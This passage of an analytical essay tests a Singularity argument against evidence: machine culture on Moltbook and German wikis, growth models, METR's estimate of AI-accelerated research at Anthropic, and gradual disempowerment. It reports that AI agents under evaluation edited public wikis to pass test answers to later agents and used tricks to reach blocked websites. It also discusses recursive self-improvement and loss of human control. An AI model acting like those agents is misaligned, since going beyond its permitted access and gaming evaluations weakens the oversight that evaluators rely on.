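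The reply is convincing on the second point. In any case, the source of the models' knowledge matters little for culture. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention that economics students coordinate better than other people in such games, but that doesn't make the students' conventions less real. The experiment's limits are that the researchers supplied the letters and the reward, and that a group that has agreed on M has nothing further to improve.

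### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, seemed to show machine culture on a much larger scale, and Elon Musk called it an early stage of the Singularity. Within days of its opening in late January 2026, agents had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism, published manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a private language.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of this the agents did on their own. Most of the agents ran on software that wakes them on a timer, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, and repeated prompting by a person should make those intervals less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took to mean that they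 ran by themselves. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which suggested human influence, and the rest were unclear.

None of the six most famous themes, including the religion and the manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous account. The phrase "my human" came from the site's instructions to agents. Four accounts that probably belonged to one person wrote about a third of the comments in the first part of the study, nearly all on a single day.

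These are percentages of accounts, not posts. The regular accounts posted about twice as often as the irregular ones, so agents running by themselves probably wrote more than 15.3% of the posts. Posting times also don't show who decided what an agent would say, since a person can write an agent's standing instructions and let a timer trigger its posts. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. But Li reports in one place that human-operated agents came back first and in another that the timer-driven ones did, so the check does little to validate the method. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers the site's first two months, concludes that nobody can tell from the data whether a given account is autonomous. It is fair to say that people prompted much of Moltbook's best-known content, but the data don't support an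 exact figure.

Even agents that write their own posts may learn nothing from one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared each agent's most and least popular posts with what it wrote next. If agents learned from votes, their later posts should have moved towards the popular ones, but they did so no more than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like it either. The paper calls these findings "interaction without influence".

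Moltbook's forums did become more distinct, however. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 of them over 100 days and found that a measure of the difference between their vocabularies rose by about a third. But agents that stayed for a long time did not come to write more alike. New agents already resembled the forum they chose, and those that fitted in stayed slightly longer, an average of 3.7 weeks rather than 3.4. So Moltbook shows some selection but very little transmission. The agents' hidden instructions, which people often write, may explain part of this selection.

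### Notes on a German wiki

The best evidence for premise 3 comes from a few small German wikis, websites that anyone can edit, which nobody built for AI agents. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on timed questions that required figures from public statistics sites. Each agent got five or six questions in a row, with a wait between them, and OpenAI then deleted its working environment. Some agents discovered that they could edit these wikis from inside the test. Although nobody had asked them to help one another, an agent on its fourth question would post its questions and answers there so that another still on its second could prepare.

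*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) examines 1,201 usernames from the wikis' complete records. The agents could call themselves anything, but they built names such as OpenAIResearchHelperMay08 from only 256 pieces. If "Scout" appeared in two of the last ten names, roughly two in ten newcomers used it. They copied wording in the same way. Some pages called the fourth question "R4" and others "#4", and a newcomer usually wrote whichever form was already on the page. Since each agent remembered nothing after its test, these habits could pass from one group to the next only through the wiki.

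This is transmission between machines, with variation and without anyone directing it. People set the test, and a moderator eventually deleted almost all the pages, but no person chose the names or the wording.

Selection is less certain. De Marzo and colleagues simulated newcomers that copied each piece of their name from one of the last thirty names, or made up a new piece 7% of the time. The simulation produced 252 different pieces, almost exactly the real number, although nothing in it made one piece better than another. Similar models fit changes in the popularity of first names. But a username's wording hardly affects whether an agent passes its test, so one would least expect useful variants to spread among names. The answers and the tricks for reaching blocked websites would be a better place to look, but the study did not analyse whether good ones spread further than bad ones.

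The agents' training also limited how much they copied. Where a page contained only the word "confirmed", agents still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. Sperber described this kind of pull towards a familiar form in people.

| Evidence | Transmission | Variation | Selection | Accumulation | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading programs | Mostly through people | Yes | Yes, by profit | Yes, through people | No |
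| Letter game (Flint Ashery and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, among given letters | Partly | No | Only in which letter won |
| Moltbook | Very little | Yes | Weak | No sign | Unclear |
| German wikis (De Marzo and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Largely |

### Building on what came before

The wikis kept answers for later agents to use, which is a first step towards accumulation. But the agents did little to organize the wikis. By the end, 88% of the 3,769 pages had no links from other pages. De Marzo and colleagues did not measure whether the last agents did better than the first.

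Researchers have come closer to accumulation in experiments they designed to produce it. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages and passed some of them on to new agents, including weaker ones that could not have invented a language themselves. That meets an important part of the condition, since a learner acquires something it could not have created alone. *GlossoGen* describes this as a foundation for cumulative culture rather than an example of it. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports cumulative culture in a simulated world, where agents extended one another's creations and set up institutions. But this happened only when the researchers set several factors correctly, such as how hard it was to survive and how easily agents could find earlier work. Otherwise the societies collapsed or stopped developing. *TerraLingua* concludes that neither scale nor intelligence is enough, which counts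 against the idea that accumulation will begin by itself once there are enough clever agents online.

Habits can also pass between models more slowly, through training. Companies train new models on text from the Internet, including text that earlier models wrote, so a habit can reach the next generation even if no agent remembers anything. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that repeated training on machine-made text can lead to "model collapse", in which common patterns crowd out rare ones and the output becomes less and less varied. Companies can avoid this by filtering the data and adding human work, but then people direct the selection.

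### A technology for human culture

Cosma Shalizi, who thinks the Singularity ended in 1918, set out a different view of these models in 2025 with Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and James Evans. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), they argue that large models have more in common with the printing press, markets and bureaucracies than with intelligent agents. A model summarizes and reorganizes what people have written, losing some of the detail. When somebody asks a chatbot how to prune an apple tree, the answer comes from generations of gardeners. On this view, a model has no more culture of its own than a library does.

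*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes three Moltbook agents that borrowed a method from Islamic scholarship to check whether new software and their own stored memories were trustworthy. In the original method, which people developed more than a thousand years ago, a report about the Prophet Muhammad comes with a list of the people who passed it on. The agents' use of it was new, and Lewis argues that their posting patterns rule out a person writing for them.

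*Memetic Capture* (2026) objects that earlier technologies only carried human culture, whereas AI can produce, select and transmit culture itself and could in principle replace people altogether. The German wikis support the first half of this claim. The agents did something very like reading each other's work and publishing revised versions, which a printing press does not do. The second half depends heavily on the words "in principle", since the agents got their language, their task and most of their habits from people.

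The two views imply different outcomes if people stop contributing. If Farrell and his co-authors are right, models that learn only from one another should run out of new material, as they do in model collapse. AlphaGo Zero is the best reason to doubt that this must happen, because it kept improving without any human games. But the rules of Go determine the winner of every game, so the program could learn which moves were better. A computer can also check a mathematical proof, but there is no such test for most of what people call culture, from jokes to religions.

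## Whether the process feeds on itself

Premise 4, that the process feeds on itself, does not depend on machine culture, so it needs its own evidence. It also needs a more exact meaning, because a savings account feeds on itself too, in that its interest earns interest, but it is not a Singularity.

### How strong the feedback has to be

A short equation separates the cases:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the amount of whatever is growing, such as technology or population, and dA/dt is how much it grows per year. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly growth depends on the amount already there. If p is 0, there is no feedback, and A grows by the same amount every year. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the yearly growth, and if p is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

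Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.02 a year, so growth begins at 2% a year for any value of p. A then grows as follows.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

All three columns show positive feedback, since a larger A always means more growth per year. But with p at 0.5, A = (1 + 0.01t)², where t is the number of years, and the growth rate falls from 2% a year to 1.3% by year 50. The first doubling takes 41 years and the second takes 59. With p at 1, A = e^(0.02t), and every doubling takes about 35 years. With p at 2, A = 1/(1 − 0.02t). The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and so on. These times add up to 50 years, when the formula divides by zero. The gaps between the dates on Land's list shrink in the same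 pattern.

So positive feedback leads to a Singularity in the mathematical sense only if p is above 1, and even then the date may be far off. With p at 1.1 and everything else the same, A becomes infinite after 500 years.

It is also hard to measure p early on, because the three columns differ by about 3% after ten years and nobody can measure "technology" that precisely. The value of p can also change over time. *From AGI to ASI* points out that in finite systems, something usually slows growth of the third kind long before it becomes infinite, and the curve becomes S-shaped. The paper credits Ray Solomonoff with first applying this kind of growth to self-improving AI in 1985.

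### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known attempt to find a p above 1 in real data had a date in its title. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal Science. They had collected about two dozen estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years and fitted this formula to them:

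N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026 gives nearly the same result. For 1900, the full formula gives about 1.5 billion people, and the true figure was about 1.6 billion. As the years run out, the population in the formula becomes infinite. In the growth equation, p is almost exactly 2.

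The choice of day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the margin of error was five and a half years either way, but the reasoning behind the formula was more serious. Most animals compete with one another for food, so crowding slows their population growth, but people can talk to one another and cooperate, so a larger population finds more ways to feed a still larger one. The three researchers suggested that one could treat a sufficiently connected humanity as a single player in a game against nature, which is close to the idea of a global brain.

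The fit looked good partly because this loop was real, and for most of history better farming led to more people. It also looked good because the older data were imprecise. The formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, whereas most modern estimates lie between 170 and 300 million. A formula with three adjustable numbers can also follow almost any series that rises faster and faster.

At first, the population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1975 it was about 4.1 billion, compared with a predicted 3.6 billion, and it stayed above the predicted level until the mid-1990s. But its growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2% a year, while the formula had it rising to 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. On the predicted date, there were about 8.3 billion people, and the population was growing by less than 1% a year.

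One link in the loop had broken. People kept inventing, and food and medicine kept improving, but this no longer led to larger families. As countries grew richer and women gained schooling and contraception, they had fewer children. Two thousand years of data contained no sign of this change, because both links had held for nearly all of that time. Judged by total population, the formula seemed roughly right for thirty years after 1960, although the trouble was visible in the growth rate by the mid-1970s.

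### Nordhaus's tests

A feedback loop that runs through machines might last longer than one that depends on population growth, because it would not weaken when people choose to have smaller families. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a loop in American economic statistics. He defined "Singularity" as economic growth of more than 20% a year. Rich countries usually grow by 2 or 3%.

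His model has two inputs: labour, and "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves quickly. The outcome depends on how easily one can replace the other, as when an accountant replaces clerks with software. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, businesses spend a growing share of their money on computing as computing gets cheaper. If it is below 1, they spend a shrinking share, and the things computers can't replace, such as a baker's flour, limit economic growth.

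Nordhaus ran the model with a fixed workforce, information capital that improved by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth looked ordinary for decades but became extremely fast after about 70 years, when the economy consisted almost entirely of information capital producing more information capital. By then, workers received a tiny share of income, but their wages were still rising rapidly. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that the rate of innovation in this model never changes. The acceleration comes from investment, which makes it closer to Land's loop of trade and machinery than to Good's intelligence explosion.

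Nordhaus then asked whether the American economy looked like the model. His data end between 2012 and 2015.

| What he measured | What a Singularity requires | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| How easily capital replaces labour | An elasticity above 1 | Unclear, since it is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | A rising rate | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income | A rise towards 100% | Yes, by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
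| Capital compared with output | A faster and faster rise | No: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | A rise towards 100% | Yes, but it would take more than a century to dominate |
| Productivity outside the computer industry | Fast growth that official figures for computing had missed | No |

Nordhaus used the last test to respond to Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who thought the statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus accepted that they missed some of it. But if banks and hospitals were getting much better computers than the figures showed, they should have had unexplained productivity gains, and on the whole they did not.

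He also found that, across 89 kinds of consumer goods and services since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending. When televisions get cheaper, for example, households spend much of the savings on rent and doctors. This works against acceleration, because an industry that progresses quickly can become a smaller part of the economy as a result. The effect on growth is small, about a tenth of a percentage point a year.

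Nordhaus calculated that the energy needed for one computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, a 1940s computer. Scarce energy therefore need not stop growth soon, and he did not rely on physical limits in his argument.

A decade later, the signs have moved slightly towards a Singularity. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour's share of income in American non-farm business fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947, leaving about 46% for capital. In Nordhaus's model, growth takes off when capital's share reaches 80%, which would happen in the 2090s at his rate of half a percentage point a year. Output per hour grew by roughly 2 to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than in most of the 2010s but no faster than around 2000. Information capital has probably changed most. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that investment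 in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. That can't last much longer, since anything that starts at 1% of an economy and grows at that rate would equal the whole economy in about five years.

These figures are a fair test of whether runaway growth has begun in the economy as a whole, and it has not. But they are a poor early warning, because growth in Nordhaus's simulation looked normal until fairly late, and a feedback loop inside a few companies would hardly show in national statistics.

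### AI that speeds up AI research

The most important evidence about such a loop is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They held some fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment for the work.

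METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On its main measure, an index that combines the results of many tests into one score, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

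METR was confident that more computers did not explain the faster progress, because the computing power used for training had not grown any faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, and if the pace really had doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models only 1.2 times as fast as before.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with an older model, they had estimated about half that gain.

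There is good reason to distrust such ratings. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the summary of a trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had added 19%. AI has improved a lot since then, and METR (2026) thought in February that programmers were probably getting more out of it. But a repeat of the experiment had run into trouble because many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

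Counting output avoids self-flattery but has its own difficulties. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. But writing code is only part of research. If it took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, while everything else stayed the same, the whole job would go about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa used more elaborate economic models and estimated a speedup of more than 2 times from coding tools alone, assuming the new code was as good as the old and no wordier.

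Nordhaus uses airline pilots to illustrate why the remaining human part matters so much. Cutting an airliner's crew from two pilots to one doubles productivity per pilot, but cutting it from one to none makes that productivity infinite. By METR's account, Anthropic's research had not reached that last step, because AI was still mostly assisting the company's researchers rather than doing research by itself, though there were signs that this would soon change.

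### One doubling or many

If the pace has doubled, AI may have raised k in the growth equation once, as a word processor speeds up a writer once, and progress will continue at the new pace. Or p may be above 1, so that each better model speeds up work on the next by more than the last one did. Only the second would be an intelligence explosion, and a single year of faster progress is not enough to distinguish the two. The index can't be used to estimate p either, because the size of its points is arbitrary.

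Taken literally, the staff's ratings suggest a rather weak loop, since people who are 12 times as productive are making only about twice as much progress. They may be exaggerating, or their extra work may be held up by slower steps such as long training runs. METR saw no serious bottleneck in ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it said its view had changed several times as it learned more. It also listed reasons why it might have underestimated or overestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, which would favour a p above 1, but Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in the years that served as the baseline.

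Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this included the analysis of bottlenecks, the most useful part for judging whether the acceleration will continue. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process in Good's argument.) In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

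So the public has to rely on METR's judgement. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which counts in its favour. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully automatic self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes a trend about one year old will continue, and the population forecast of 1960 failed even though it drew on two thousand years of data.

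Anthropic has made a more cautious claim, saying in a document published in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* explains that the company's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met if the company observes or expects AI to double the normal pace of progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the August document called a factor above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

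On 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic has a reason to sound fast-growing before it sells shares, but meeting the threshold also obliges it to consider costly new safety measures. Because the statement is partly a forecast, it adds little to METR's evidence that the loop is already running.

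### Tools that make better tools

Jon Crowcroft's remark to Live Science about tools that make better tools is also a reply to talk of self-improving AI. He mentions that OpenAI and Mark Handley, a professor at University College London, recently used AI agents to rewrite the software that moves data around OpenAI's data centres, but he puts this in the same tradition as compilers.

For example, programmers often use a compiler to improve itself. They write a better version, compile it with the old one, then use the new version to compile its own code, which produces a faster compiler. If they compile the same code again with the faster compiler, they get an identical program, so any further gain has to wait until a person has another idea.

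Crowcroft is therefore right that tools making tools is no evidence of a Singularity. Two centuries of machines making machines produced fairly steady percentage growth. His reply is weaker against the possibility that AI might also supply the next idea. He expected such AI to arrive slowly, but METR's figures, published some months after the interview, suggest a faster pace.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that AI can yet supply the ideas. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended tasks where it can't. When they had leading AI agents write research papers from start to finish, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Neither METR's estimate nor the Riemann proof contradicts them, since the estimate applies only to well-specified tasks and a computer could check every line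 of the proof. How much this matters depends on how much of AI research is open-ended. Choosing which experiment is worth a month of computing time is open-ended, but a test score then shows whether the new model is better. They plan to repeat their tests as models improve, which seems wise, since such results have gone out of date quickly.

They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they also argue that people and organizations will set the pace at which society changes. AI may find new drugs much faster, for example, but trials in patients still take years, because doctors must wait to see whether patients get better and regulators want evidence that the drugs are safe. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out which parts of this testing could safely go faster. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already argued that inventing methods, building products and getting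 people to use them happen at different speeds, so the largest effects would take decades.

Nordhaus's results fit this view well. Computing improved rapidly for half a century while productivity growth slowed, as one would expect if the slow parts of the economy limit overall growth. But the argument is weaker against a feedback loop inside an AI company. Anthropic does not need a clinical trial before it uses one model to help build the next, and its staff can start using a new tool the day it is ready. Institutions constrain the company mainly through its data centres, which need land, electricity, permits and a great deal of money.

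### Laboratories or the network

The money comes from markets and has its own feedback loop. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes how revenue pays for computing power, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue. By his figures, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in the part of 2026 his data covered. This rising rate looks like growth with a p above 1.

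Todd's more mundane explanation is that Anthropic, which had been growing by about 10 times a year, was becoming a larger part of the total, while OpenAI had been growing by 3 to 4 times. If one company has sales of 90 that triple every year and another has sales of 10 that grow tenfold, their combined sales grow 3.7 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.9 times in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. The apparent acceleration ends when the faster company makes up nearly the whole total. Doubling times that seem to be shrinking therefore call for caution, because a mixture like this can produce them.

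Still, the loop Todd describes is real, and the laboratories depend on it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had about $131 billion before its listing and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Customers and investors have to supply the difference. According to *From AGI to ASI*, better chips multiply computing power for AI by 1.5 a year, larger investment by 2.5 and more efficient algorithms by 3. AI researchers can directly speed up the improvement in algorithms, but the other two factors depend largely on factories and on people willing to pay.

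None of this requires the automated transactions in the original claim. AI research could continue without the programs that trade shares, bid for advertisements or buy headphones, as long as somebody paid for the chips, although the economy would be in serious trouble if those programs all stopped tomorrow. If the leading laboratories stopped their research instead, trading and bidding would go on at much the same speed as today, but the best evidence of acceleration would be gone. The race for speed between trading firms could not replace that evidence, because it is close to a physical limit.

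The argument in six premises needs a single process to satisfy the first five, and neither automated transactions nor AI research clearly does. The network of automated transactions is fast, worldwide and full of behaviour nobody planned, but there is no good evidence that its growth feeds on itself at an increasing rate. AI research may well do so, but it happens in a few companies where people still choose most of the experiments.

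A defender could argue that competition connects AI that improves AI with automated transactions. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. This fits Land's account of a market that pushes firms to build more capable machines whether or not anyone thinks it wise. But the race is between a handful of AI companies and has very little to do with automated trading and shopping. If METR is right about when the pace changed, the race began to feed on itself in late 2025 or 2026, about five centuries after the date Land gave in "Meltdown".

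## Whether people can still steer or stop it

A race that feeds on itself could still end if somebody called it off. Premise 5 says that nobody can, because people have lost the ability to steer or stop the process. Much of the evidence for it so far has been about speed, and speed takes away only one of several kinds of control. A ride in a driverless taxi separates four of them:

- approving each act: the car steers and brakes without asking the passenger, who could not answer in time anyway;
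- predicting the outcome: the passenger knows roughly when the car will arrive, though not which lane it will take;
- halting the system: a button makes the car pull over, and the company that runs the cars can call in the whole fleet;
- setting its aims: the passenger chose the destination.

The passenger gives up approval by getting in, but keeps most other forms of control. People likewise can't approve each deal made by programs that trade in millionths of a second, but the programs' owners can still switch them off or give them different instructions. Premise 5 is about halting systems and setting their aims. Both become harder when people can't predict what a system will do, since they will switch it off late if they don't see trouble coming, but both remain possible.

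Most of the better arguments for premise 5 come from people who accept that the switches exist but think that nobody is in a position to use them. Stopping a system can do harm, just as a passenger who stops a car on a motorway in the rain may be worse off than before.

### Technology without a driver

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in the 1950s, when hardly any business owned a computer, that technology had already escaped human direction. He called his subject technique, which *The Sociology of Technique*, a chapter in a study of his work, describes as the rational method of reaching an organization's goals as efficiently as the day's technology and social organization allow. Assembly lines, advertising campaigns and filing systems are all techniques.

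Ellul thought technique was self-augmenting. A faster loom creates a need for faster spinning, and thousands of people solve such problems one at a time without any of them choosing the overall direction. He also thought the choice between methods had become automatic. Once people have measured two methods and found one more efficient, they no more choose between them than they choose whether 4 is larger than 3. He concluded that technical progress within a civilization is irreversible and grows geometrically.

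Even if Ellul was right that progress is geometric, geometric growth is exponential and would not lead to a Singularity in the mathematical sense. His claim that progress is irreversible bears more directly on premise 5, but it has exceptions. CFCs were cheap, effective, nonflammable coolants, yet governments made industry give them up under the 1987 ozone treaty. Ellul could reply that industry only switched to another coolant, and that an international treaty is itself a technique. But that reply would mean nothing could count against his theory, which is also the problem with Land's definition of capital.

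Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examined the idea more critically. Winner asked "What governs?" rather than "Who governs?", as quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*. He wanted to know whether an advanced society has requirements that its leaders must meet whatever their character. Cars, for example, are useless without roads, fuel and traffic control, and each of these needs suppliers of its own. According to The Society Pages, Winner called this a "chain of reciprocal dependency" and called the dependence it creates the technological imperative. A minister can still close a road, but as daily life depends more on cars, there are fewer roads that a minister could close and stay in office.

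Winner also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the available technical means, according to Mars Hill Audio's introduction to an excerpt from the book. For example, a teacher might start making videos about chemistry, find that the site's ranking program favours explosions, and end up making videos about those instead. People could lose control over their aims in this way while keeping every formal power to set them. This is hard to measure because people also change their aims for good reasons, and some chemistry teachers may prefer making videos about explosions.

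Winner named a section of his last chapter "Luddism as Epistemology", after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. He suggested that people deliberately take some technologies apart, or unplug them for a while, to learn what depends on them. That would test premise 5 in practice. Stock markets and AI companies have since run small versions of this test, though not for Winner's reasons.

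### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any machine rebelling. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and, less obviously, because these institutions need people. Companies need workers, whose wages pay for most of what companies sell. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Similarly, a state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and engineers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.

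If AI did most work better and more cheaply, institutions would no longer need people to do it. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, machines outcompete people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

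Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test of the theory. Saudi Arabia does not tax its citizens' wages and has no elected parliament, which fits. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and has remained one. A state that no longer needs its citizens' labour may therefore keep serving them if they already firmly control it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may struggle to vote to stop the process even if they notice it, because losing influence in one place makes it harder to defend influence elsewhere. Voters might demand laws to protect jobs, but companies that have profited from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. Expectations also speed the process up. If translation looks likely to disappear as a career, fewer students learn it, and soon there are fewer people who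 could do the work without AI.

Jedlička points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a weakness, because people who see their influence shrinking have a strong motive to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for resistance, though they do not claim that it is impossible.

Their argument could support premise 5, but it describes a later stage than the present one. They wrote in January 2025 that individual people still guided most economic activity. Labour's share of American business income recently fell to a record low, which would be expected early in the process they describe but could have other causes.

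### Free to leave, unable to stop

Competition may prevent people from using the control they still have. Suppose ten delivery companies let AI agents buy their fuel, and each spends 2% of its sales revenue on staff to check the purchases. If one company drops the checks, it can cut its prices by 2% and take customers from the rest. All ten might prefer that everyone kept checking, yet each has a reason to stop. Any of them can also give up the agents altogether, but the other nine will carry on and probably gain its customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to face this problem, and some of them to become uncompetitive.

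AI companies are in a similar position. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a new monitoring system adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for this. Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI had already written in its April 2025 safety rules, quoted by AiNews, that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

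The same reasoning applies to countries. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). President Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information about AI dangers, but later said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot".

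Leaving a market can make matters worse for those who stay. When many firms withdrew from the share market during the crash of 6 May 2010, some of the remaining orders went through at absurd prices.

Competition does trap companies into continuing, but only while their rivals are free to continue. A company loses little by stopping if its rivals have to stop at the same moment, so somebody with authority over all of them can order a halt that none of them could manage alone. Stock markets have had rules for such halts for decades.

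### Stopping a market

American exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the severe crash of 1987. If a broad share index falls far enough in one day, trading stops on every exchange at once. The crash of May 2010 hit many individual shares but was not broad enough to trigger a halt, so regulators added a rule for single shares that June. The new rule stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% or more within five minutes (SEC, *Investor Bulletin*, 2011). At first, it covered only shares in the S&P 500.

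Its flaw was that it took effect only after a trade at a bad price, so one mistaken trade could stop dealing in a healthy share. A later edition of the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the replacement, "limit up-limit down", which regulators approved in May 2012 and which began with the larger shares in April 2013. Computers calculate each share's average price over the previous five minutes and set a band around it. If the average is $100 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. If the price does not move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

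The bands prevent sales at a penny a share like those of 2010, but they do little about mini flash crashes, most of which are too small to reach them. For example, the 1.6% fall in Goldman Sachs shares in October 2008 would have been well inside a 5% band.

Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. Under the rules in force since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

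The rules had their first serious test in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the times of the trading halts to the second.

| Date | Time of the halt | Index at the close, compared with the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −5.2% |

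On 16 March people and programs sold so heavily that the index crossed the 7% line one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had completed their opening auctions. It did not reach the 13% line on any of the four days.

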